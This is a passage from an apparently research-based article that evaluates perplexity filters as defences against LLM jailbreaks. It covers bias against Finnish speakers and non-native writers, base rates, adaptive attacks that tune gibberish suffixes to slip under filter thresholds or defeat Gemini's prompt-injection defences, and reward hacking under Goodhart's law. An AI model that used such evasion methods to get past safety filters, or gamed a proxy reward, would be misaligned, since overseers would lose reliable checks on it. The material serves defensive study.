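| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues call it "untenable" to drop one harmless query in ten, though they think the filter could still be useful if other defences handled the inputs it flags.

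With ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, the windowed filter flagged fewer instructions than the whole-text filter, even though checking each window gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. This is possible because its threshold is higher. Both thresholds come from the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, and a text's least predictable window scores at least as high as the whole text. With Guanaco, the extra chances outweighed the higher threshold, and the false-alarm rate nearly tripled.

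The whole-text version flagged only instructions that were less predictable than every harmful request used to set its threshold. With Vicuna, it flagged one in nine ordinary instructions.

A defender can also set the threshold from harmless text, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* does. Its filter passed 99.9% of a separate collection of 27,630 instructions, all at least 16 tokens long, so the test did not cover shorter messages.

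### Code, sums and one-word replies

Alon and Kamfonas found that harmless prompts in correct English mostly had low perplexity under GPT-2. The harmless prompts with high perplexity were single words and short phrases, particularly ones with program code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages.

A harmless text can be this improbable for two reasons. The first is that the reference model was trained on little text of that kind. GPT-2 learned mainly from English web pages, so it predicts Python or Portuguese worse than a model trained on more of either would. A better reference model reduces these false alarms.

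Some text is unpredictable for any model. Suppose a customer pastes in a parcel-tracking number made of random digits, and the tokenizer groups the digits in threes. Each token is then one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, so the number has a perplexity of 1,000 even under a perfect model. Passwords, product keys and account numbers are unpredictable in the same way, and people often paste them into customer support chats.

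One-word replies are a separate problem because GPT-2 can't compute a perplexity for them. Alon and Kamfonas found 33 different ones in the GPT-4 conversations they used, including "yes", "thanks" and "continue". In most programming languages, a comparison with an undefined number comes out false, so a simple filter would let these messages through by accident. A two-token message does have a perplexity, but it depends only on the second token. If that token has a probability of 1 in 3,000, the message has a perplexity of 3,000, three times the threshold that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

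They made a second sample with only the first message of each conversation, which they considered more relevant to the attacks they were studying. A filter that checks only first messages would avoid many of these short replies, but it would miss attacks that come later.

### Why Finnish fails and Chinese passes

The n-gram paper tested how much its filter depends on language by translating 300 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, into 12 languages and counting how many the filter rejected. The filter rejected one of the 300 requests in the original English (0.3%).

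| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Korean | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | Chinese | 0.0% |

All of these requests were harmful, but the filter passed the same requests in English, so it must have been reacting to the language rather than the harm. It would probably reject harmless Finnish at a similar rate, although the paper didn't measure this.

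The filter's token counts come from a collection that is officially English-only but contains some text in other languages. The filter uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, which also works best on English. The paper attributes much of the variation to *morphology*, the way a language builds its words. Finnish often uses endings where English uses separate words. For example, "talossanikin" means "in my house too". A tokenizer with few Finnish words in its vocabulary has to split this word into fragments that rarely follow one another in English text.

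Morphology can't be the whole explanation, though. The paper classes Russian as morphologically hard and French as simple, yet the filter rejected 1.0% of the Russian requests and 37.7% of the French ones. The alphabet fits the figures better. The average rejection rate is 43% for the eight foreign languages written in Latin letters and 0.3% for the four in other scripts. Morphology seems to matter among the languages in Latin letters, where Finnish, Hungarian, Polish and Czech have the highest rates, but Turkish is an exception.

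The filter's smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every token pair, may explain why the alphabet matters so much. A window exceeds the threshold when it contains several pairs whose first token is common in the collection but whose second token never follows it there. Finnish text can easily contain such pairs, because it shares short fragments such as "on" and "in" with English but often follows them with different tokens.

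A token from a script that never appears in the collection has a count of zero, so smoothing makes all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely to follow it. A window of such tokens has a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the threshold of 38,276, so the filter can't reject a text in that script.

The collection does contain some Chinese, and the tokenizer often splits Chinese characters into single bytes. Only 64 different bytes can follow the first byte of a character, so these byte pairs soon become common in the counts, and the perplexity falls further. The paper concludes that the filter generalises well to different languages on average, but the 0% for Chinese is weaker evidence than it seems, because a filter that can hardly ever flag text in that script would produce the same figure.

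Zychlinski and Kainan's characters-per-token filter has nearly the opposite fault, because it flags ordinary Chinese as encoded English. The developer's choice of statistic could therefore affect which languages people can use with a chatbot.

A low overall false positive rate can hide a very high rate for a small group of users. Suppose that 99% of a service's harmless inputs are in English and 1% are in Finnish, and that the filter flags 0.1% of the English inputs and 68.7% of the Finnish ones. The overall rate is only about 0.8%, even though the Finnish users can hardly use the service and their inputs make up 87% of the false positives.

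### When low perplexity is the suspicious sign

The best-known dispute about perplexity and fairness is over programs that try to detect machine-written text. Language models tend to produce predictable text, so many of these programs flag text with *low* perplexity, whereas a filter for optimised suffixes flags text with high perplexity.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors of machine-written text on two sets of essays written by people (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven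 flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

The two groups differed in age, topic and setting as well as in native language. To test whether word choice was responsible, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and simplify that of the American ones. The average false positive rate fell to 11.8% for the TOEFL essays, even though a machine had now rewritten them, and rose to 56.7% for the American ones. This is good evidence that vocabulary strongly affects the scores, whoever the writer is.

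Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference with a submission deadline before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.035). Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

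Later work has qualified the finding but not settled it. According to Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Turnitin replied that its detector's false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin sells the detector, so this is a company's account of its own product. In a video from ETS, the testing organisation, Jiang describes detectors built for essays in the GRE, an admissions test, with an accuracy close to 100%. Accuracy that high leaves little room for false positives on the scale that Liang and colleagues found, so training a detector on the kind of essay it will judge may remove much of the problem.

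The largest follow-up avoids comparing different groups of writers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, collected 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, each in the author's version and in a version corrected by a professional editor. They ran 13 detectors on both. For the documents from before ChatGPT, the results ranged from one extreme to the other:

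| Detector | Author's version flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The figures for log-likelihood and Binoculars deserve little weight. Log-likelihood, which carries the same information as perplexity, appears to do badly in the first row, while Binoculars, which compares probabilities from two language models, appears nearly perfect. But Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them, without adjusting it for each one. They also included no machine-written texts for comparison, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 0% too. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied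 the documents.

The changes between versions are more reliable, because the author and the content stay the same. Editing shifted the log-likelihood scores slightly towards "machine-written", whereas ChatGPT's changes to the TOEFL essays had made them look more human. The two results are compatible if non-native writing has a smaller vocabulary, which makes it more predictable, and more mistakes, which make it less predictable. ChatGPT enlarged the vocabulary, while the editors also removed mistakes.

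A perplexity filter for attacks should therefore be more likely to flag non-native writers who make many spelling mistakes than those who write simple, correct English. The findings of Liang and colleagues apply more directly to checks that flag predictable text, such as a typicality test or NVIDIA's check that divides length by perplexity.

Chambers and Kelley studied autistic people, another group that has reported false accusations. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. With posts cut to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Perplexity doesn't explain the gap, because posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average, and the detector was less likely to flag posts with high perplexity.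 The forum is only a rough guide to whether a writer is autistic.

The detector in that study appears to be the RoBERTa classifier that Park and colleagues also tested. At the same threshold of 0.5, it flagged under 2% of Reddit posts and 93% of unedited documents from the editing company. A false positive rate measured on one kind of text can therefore be almost useless for predicting the rate on another.

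### When harmful inputs are rare

Even if a filter treated all users alike, most of its alarms could still be false. The reason is that harmless inputs far outnumber harmful ones on most services. If π is the share of inputs that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, 1,000 of them harmful, and its filter has a recall of 96%. The filter catches 960 harmful inputs. If its false positive rate is 6.3%, the average that Jain and colleagues measured for their whole-text filter, it also flags about 62,900 of the 999,000 harmless inputs.

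| False positive rate | Harmful inputs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 960 | about 62,900 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 960 | about 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 0.1% | 960 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 960 | about 100 | 91% |

Better recall would barely raise the share of flags that are right. If the filter in the first row caught all 1,000 harmful inputs, that share would rise from 1.5% to 1.6%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of inputs that are harmful.

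Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten entries each, so 1 entry in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. If a detector catches all of these entries and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces this to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even if the detector still catches every intrusion entry. Axelsson therefore calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor for such systems.

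He also worried about the people who have to respond to alarms. He found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. By that standard, the filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% is already borderline.

When a chatbot filter blocks inputs automatically, users have to deal with its false alarms, rather than an operator who might lose patience with them. If a filter flags 6.3% of harmless inputs at random, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day has a 73% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. At 0.1%, the chance is 2%. Real filters don't flag inputs at random, so a programmer or a Finnish speaker could be blocked far more often than these figures suggest, and someone who writes plain English far less often.

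The example favours the filter because it assumes that all 1,000 harmful inputs are of a kind that perplexity can detect. Suppose that only 50 of them contain optimised suffixes and the other 950 are ordinary prose that the filter passes. With a recall of 96% on the suffixes, the filter catches 48 harmful inputs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one flagged input in 22 is harmful. At 6.3%, about one in 1,300 is, which is worse than picking inputs at random, since one input in 1,000 is harmful.

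## What happens when attackers know about the filter?

The 96% recall in the last example applies to attackers who don't know about the filter. Attackers who do know can look for an input that works and scores below the threshold. An *adaptive test* measures how often they succeed. The first adaptive tests of perplexity filters, in 2023, suggested that the filters would remain effective, but stronger tests in 2025 contradicted this.

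### An encouraging start

Jain and colleagues took 100 requests from AdvBench and looked for suffixes that were both effective and predictable. As the suffixes became more predictable, they worked less often, and soon they worked no better than the request alone. At that point nearly all of the suffixes passed the whole-text filter, but only about one in five passed the windowed filter.

The most successful variant worked in 52% of attempts and passed the windowed filter in 32%. The paper doesn't give the share of suffixes that did both, but it can't be higher than 32%.

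In research on images, attackers who also try to evade detection usually achieve both aims. They can change each of an image's thousands of numbers by a tiny amount. A 20-token suffix has only 20 positions, and every change replaces a whole token. Jain and colleagues therefore thought text might be easier to defend than images.

### Stronger attacks on ten models

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports tests with stronger attacks and reaches the opposite conclusion. The tests used 300 requests from HarmBench and ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used the filter based on counts of token pairs, with a threshold that passes 99.9% of natural text.

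The paper compares five automated attack methods. GCG is Zou and colleagues' search method, PRS is a newer method based on random search, and the other three produce more readable text. These are the average success rates over the ten models:

| Method | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
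| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% as GCG's average when not adapted, but its own figures for the ten models average about 1%.)

When attackers adapt PRS to the filter, the filter lowers its success rate by only 7 percentage points, though it would appear to stop PRS completely in a test without adaptation. Adapted PRS succeeds far more often than the methods that produce readable text, so an attacker would still do best with a suffix.

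The filter's effect varied between models. On Starling-7B, PRS succeeded in 96% of attempts with or without the filter. Its success rate fell most on Llama-2-7B, from 82% to 63%.

The adapted suffixes were still gibberish, but with scores that the filter accepted, an example of what researchers call adversarial Goodhart. On Llama-2-7B, their median n-gram perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold of 38,276. Their median perplexity under Llama-2-7B itself was still 56,338, higher than the 32,000 expected from guessing at random among its tokens.

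### What a stricter threshold buys

The filters in the two papers also had different false positive rates. The windowed filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, while the n-gram filter flagged about 0.1%. A stricter filter leaves an attacker fewer strings to choose from, so some of the disagreement may be about how many harmless inputs a filter can block and still be usable.

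The n-gram paper measured this trade-off on Llama-2-7B with 50 HarmBench requests. PRS succeeded on 90% of them without a filter and on 62% with the usual threshold. With a stricter threshold that passed only 95% of natural text, PRS succeeded on at most about 25%.

That is a large reduction, but a filter that flagged 5% of harmless inputs would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million. The true number would probably be higher, because the paper seems to set its thresholds on windows of eight tokens, and most prompts contain several windows. If a harmless prompt had four independent windows, each with a 5% chance of being flagged, the filter would flag nearly 19% of such prompts.

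The 25% figure may also overstate how well the strict filter would work on other models, since the usual threshold had helped most on Llama-2-7B. The paper tested the suffixes from this experiment on larger models, including several versions of GPT. The suffixes, even those found under strict thresholds, succeeded more often than their success rate on Llama-2-7B would suggest.

### Does a more expensive attack count as protection?

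The same 50 requests served to compare the n-gram filter with two filters that use Llama-2-7B's own probabilities. All three had thresholds meant to pass 99.9% of natural text. The paper measures an attacker's effort by the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs during the search:

| Filter | Success of adapted PRS | Median operations per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 |
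| N-gram | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| Llama-2-7B, windows | 62% | 23.4 × 10^16 |
| Llama-2-7B, whole text | 62% | 23.4 × 10^16 |

The filters based on Llama-2-7B multiplied the median cost of an attack by about seven, and the n-gram filter multiplied it by 1.5. The last row reuses the suffixes found against the windowed filter, all of which also passed the whole-text filter. A search aimed only at the whole-text filter might succeed more often or cost less.

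With 50 requests, 62% means 31 successes, and the exact tie between the filters is partly a coincidence. The search against the Llama-2-7B filter was also less thorough. To save computation, it ran for at most 10,000 steps, a tenth of the limit in the main experiments. A longer search might have succeeded more often, but it would have taken more computation.

Jain and colleagues count such a rise in the computation needed for an attack as real protection. They point out that attacks on language models already took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. Their own tests allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations. Real attackers also have limited computing resources, so a defence that greatly increases the computation they need will stop some of them.

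They also think researchers should worry less about attackers who know every detail of a defence. A company can keep its filter and its model secret, as Apple does with Face ID. If the model is public, an attacker can remove its safety training, so doesn't need a jailbreak.

The n-gram paper says that a filter gives a false sense of robustness if it protects a model only by making attacks take more computation. A longer search might still succeed, and the protection disappears when computers get faster or someone writes a more efficient search. The paper therefore favors a filter that takes little computation to test against, because researchers can find its weaknesses sooner.

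Both sides have a point, because Jain and colleagues ask how many attackers a filter would stop today, while the n-gram paper examines whether a successful attack exists. But a sevenfold increase in computation is small even by Jain and colleagues' standard. On a graphics processor that performs 10^14 operations per second, the median attack would take about six minutes without a filter and 39 minutes with one based on Llama-2-7B.

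Attackers who copy a suffix don't need to run the search that found it. The n-gram paper acknowledges this but argues that developers soon train their models to resist jailbreaks that become public.

The Gemini tests of planted instructions offer a second measure of cost, the number of queries to the model that each search needed. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the perplexity filter did not raise it:

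| Search method | Queries, not adapted to the filter | Queries, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 58,240 | 6,120 |
| Beam Search | 62,594 | 50,075 |
| TAP | 1,620 | 1,080 |

The adapted Beam Search and TAP attacks used fewer queries but also succeeded less often, so they weren't necessarily more efficient. The adapted Actor Critic attack, however, succeeded more often with about a tenth of the queries. Google's team estimates that a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create. Even at seven times that price, almost anyone who wanted to steal a passport number could afford it.

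### Ten broken detectors of altered images

Researchers working on image classifiers had already changed their minds in a similar way. An *adversarial example* is an image that a classifier mislabels because someone has altered it, too slightly for a person to notice. After many failed attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly, researchers tried to detect and reject them instead.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial examples and defeated them all. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who did, five of the ten provided no extra protection, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple images.

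One detector was a classifier retrained with an extra category for altered images. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to evade it, the attack succeeded every time, and the alterations were only about 10% larger on average. They found no feature that reliably set altered images apart from natural ones. The detectors had relied on features produced by the attack methods of the time.

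Carlini and Wagner also defeated the detectors without access to them, knowing only how each detector worked and how its designers had trained it. This weakens the case for relying on a secret filter, though the success of these attacks on images doesn't prove that similar attacks on text would work.

Carlini and Wagner also warn that a poor adaptive test can mislead, because the most obvious way of adapting an attack often made a detector look much stronger than it was. The 2023 tests of perplexity filters may have had this problem. The search method used in those tests had trouble finding suffixes that were both effective and predictable, but a different method found many in the 2025 tests.

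### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt claims about detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a good detector could be turned into a good classifier. A detector here is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. It is *robust* at distance ε for an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by at most ε. To be robust, a classifier that cannot reject inputs has to label all of these versions correctly.

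According to the theorem, a detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and makes no more errors. Suppose an attacker has altered an image x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because x is within that distance and the detector accepts it.

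The search may find some other image x′ first, but its label will also be right, because

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

where d is the distance between two images. Since x′ is within ε of the original and the detector has accepted it, a robust detector must have labelled it correctly.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". A receiver who only wants to detect errors can notice up to two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one codeword into the other, while a receiver who wants to correct errors can fix only one. Detection is equivalent to correction, except that it works at twice the distance. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

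Searching every nearby image would take far too long, so nobody can use the theorem to build a better classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. If a detector handles 90% of small colour photographs when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the theorem implies that a classifier exists that gets 90% right against changes of up to 4 steps. The best classifiers of the time got about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known one, though none of their designers had claimed this.

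This casts doubt on the 12 claims but doesn't prove them false, because a slow classifier might do things that a fast one can't. Tramèr considers that unlikely, since the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks. It covers small changes that leave the correct label the same, but changing one word can make a harmless request harmful. An attacker also doesn't need to keep the changes small, because nobody compares the input with an original. A perplexity filter could therefore succeed or fail without contradicting Tramèr's theorem.

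### When tests without adaptation mislead

Researchers still often test defences only against attacks that ignore them. The Gemini report measures how misleading this can be by testing eight defences against the same three search methods, with and without adaptation. Each figure is the success rate of the best of the three methods:

| Defence | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
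| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Inserting markers throughout the retrieved text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Second model checks the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Showing Gemini examples of planted instructions | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Asking Gemini whether it is under attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Warning Gemini not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Second model compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

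Looking only at the best method hides some of the largest changes. Adapting Actor Critic, for example, raised its success rate against the markers from 18.0% to 82.4%. The adapted attack did at least as well as the unadapted one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method.

Two of the eight exceptions involved the perplexity filter. Google's team suspects that in such cases the defence gives the search program poor guidance but doesn't remove the weakness. Judged by the higher of its two rates, the perplexity filter was the worst of the eight defences. The two best focus on whether the model's response reveals private data or fits the user's request, which an attacker can't change just by rewording an email.

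How a test counts successes also matters. In an earlier test on Gemini 1.5, Google's team measured the share of planted instructions that the perplexity filter detected. With a false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught 75% of the instructions from Beam Search on one version of the model and 69% on another, but none from the other two methods. On Gemini 2.0, the team instead reported the success rate of the single best set of instructions, which was 97.8% for Beam Search even without adaptation. A filter that catches three quarters of the strings in a test may do little to stop an attacker who needs only one string to pass and can send it to many people.

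Training a model to resist attacks can give the same false impression. Google's team trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions, then tested it on 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the team developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded in 94.6% of attempts. The team says it would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness without this second test.

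Some recent work on other kinds of jailbreak detector includes adaptive tests from the start. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) tests its detector against attackers who know about it and calls this the more rigorous evaluation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) studies detectors that use a model's internal signals instead of surface text features. It develops a separate attack for each of four existing detectors and compares defences by how they perform against the strongest adaptive attack tried on each.

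## What do proxy failures elsewhere in machine learning teach?

Perplexity is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and attackers exploit this when they write inputs to get past a perplexity filter. Spam filters, school admissions and chatbot training also rely on proxies, and researchers have measured or modelled how those proxies fail.

The usual name for proxy failures is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. In the paper's basic model, a regulator has a goal G but can only act on a metric M, and permits only states in which M reaches some threshold.

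A perplexity filter fits this model well. The developer is the regulator, harmlessness is the goal, and predictability is the metric. The filter passes a text only if it is predictable enough. Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss text filters, so the predictions below come from applying their definitions to this case.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, a high M usually reflects both a high G and a positive error, so selecting for M partly selects for the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The recruits will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. For a perplexity filter, the error includes anything other than harmlessness that makes a text predictable, such as standard spelling or a common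 topic. The filter will therefore favour people who write conventional English, and changing the threshold won't remove that bias.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values of a metric breaks down at extreme ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, the relationship between wind speed and height is different near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. A developer who responds to missed attacks by requiring ever more predictable text is likely to run into this problem. The most predictable texts include repeated phrases, widely copied templates and prose written by language models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks reworded by a model already tended to be more predictable than harmless prompts.

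*Causal* Goodhart arises when the regulator changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them teaches them nothing, and the marks no longer show who has learned. This variant is the most useful for understanding perplexity. The 2023 search program found strings that made chatbots comply, and the strings' unreadability was a by-product of how the program made them. If a developer puts a spell-checker in front of a chatbot, correcting the typing errors in a harmful request lowers its perplexity, but the request still asks for the same thing.

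Strangeness can't be what makes inputs harmful in general, because people write fluent jailbreaks by hand and newer search methods have produced readable ones. The suffixes in Jain and colleagues' tests did work less well as they became more predictable, so their strangeness may have contributed to their effect.

Manheim and Garrabrant use "causal" only for the regulator's own interventions. They call it *adversarial* Goodhart when someone with different goals breaks the link between the metric and the regulator's goal. Their best-known example is a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India began breeding cobras after the British offered a reward for dead ones. A perplexity filter gives attackers a reason to make their inputs more predictable, so under adversarial Goodhart we should expect attacks to become more predictable without becoming less harmful.

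*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. This objection applies to filters. An attacker who runs a new search against a filter and one who copies a role-play prompt from a forum both count as adversarial, but only the first has to work to get past the filter.

### Optimising against a learned reward

The most careful measurements of Goodhart's law in machine learning come from the training of chatbots. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict these preferences. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, using the score as a proxy for human judgement.

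Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the true quality of answers changes as the proxy score rises. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They could then optimise answers for a proxy model's score and check the gold score at every stage.

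They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

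best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In both formulas, α is the initial benefit of optimising and β determines how fast that benefit disappears.

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score curve is α − 2βd. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) = 1. The score returns to its starting value of zero at d = α/β = 4.

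| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy score would keep rising throughout the table, so someone who watched only that score would miss the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then falls similarly.

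Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it still fitted at 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one that was only fitted to existing data.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy model gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave its highest score to a description of a tornado. That proxy score was nearly four times the sponge's, but the tornado answer's gold score was −0.34. Individual questions are noisy, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

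Gao and colleagues relate the two constants to the variants of Goodhart's law. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then an answer whose proxy score is x above average has an expected gold score above average by

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Regressional Goodhart alone would therefore make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall is mainly due to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which suggests they were more robust to such answers.

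The formulas in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" probably don't cover adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, because the models studied weren't capable enough to do so. The paper warns that the formulas may break down for models that are. A perplexity filter faces adversaries from the start, so the formulas can't predict how quickly it will fail.

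*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, a surface statistic. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new formula for the same problem. In its tests, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held across different model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. The basic finding therefore also holds with a much larger gold model than the one used in 2022.

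El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* if optimising a proxy further is merely useless for the goal and *strong* if it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on how often very large gaps between the proxy and the goal occur. Perplexity seems to have such gaps, since short harmless messages can score far above real attacks. A reviewer who read only the highest-perplexity inputs could see mostly harmless messages like these.

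### When can a proxy be hacked at all?

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score on the proxy while doing badly on the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a proxy as *hackable* if it ever ranks two ways of behaving in the opposite order from the true reward. In symbols, with J for the expected total reward, there are two policies π and π′ such that

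J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

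Even the better proxy is hackable if the robots can make random choices. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first earns half a point from both the proxy and the owner, while the second earns nothing from the proxy but a full point from the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is constant. With a finite set of policies, some less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

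Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if it orders even one pair wrongly, however hard that pair is to find. Perplexity is clearly hackable as a measure of harm, because it can rank a misspelt film review as more suspicious than a plain harmful request. But almost any usable proxy is hackable under this definition, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is conservative.

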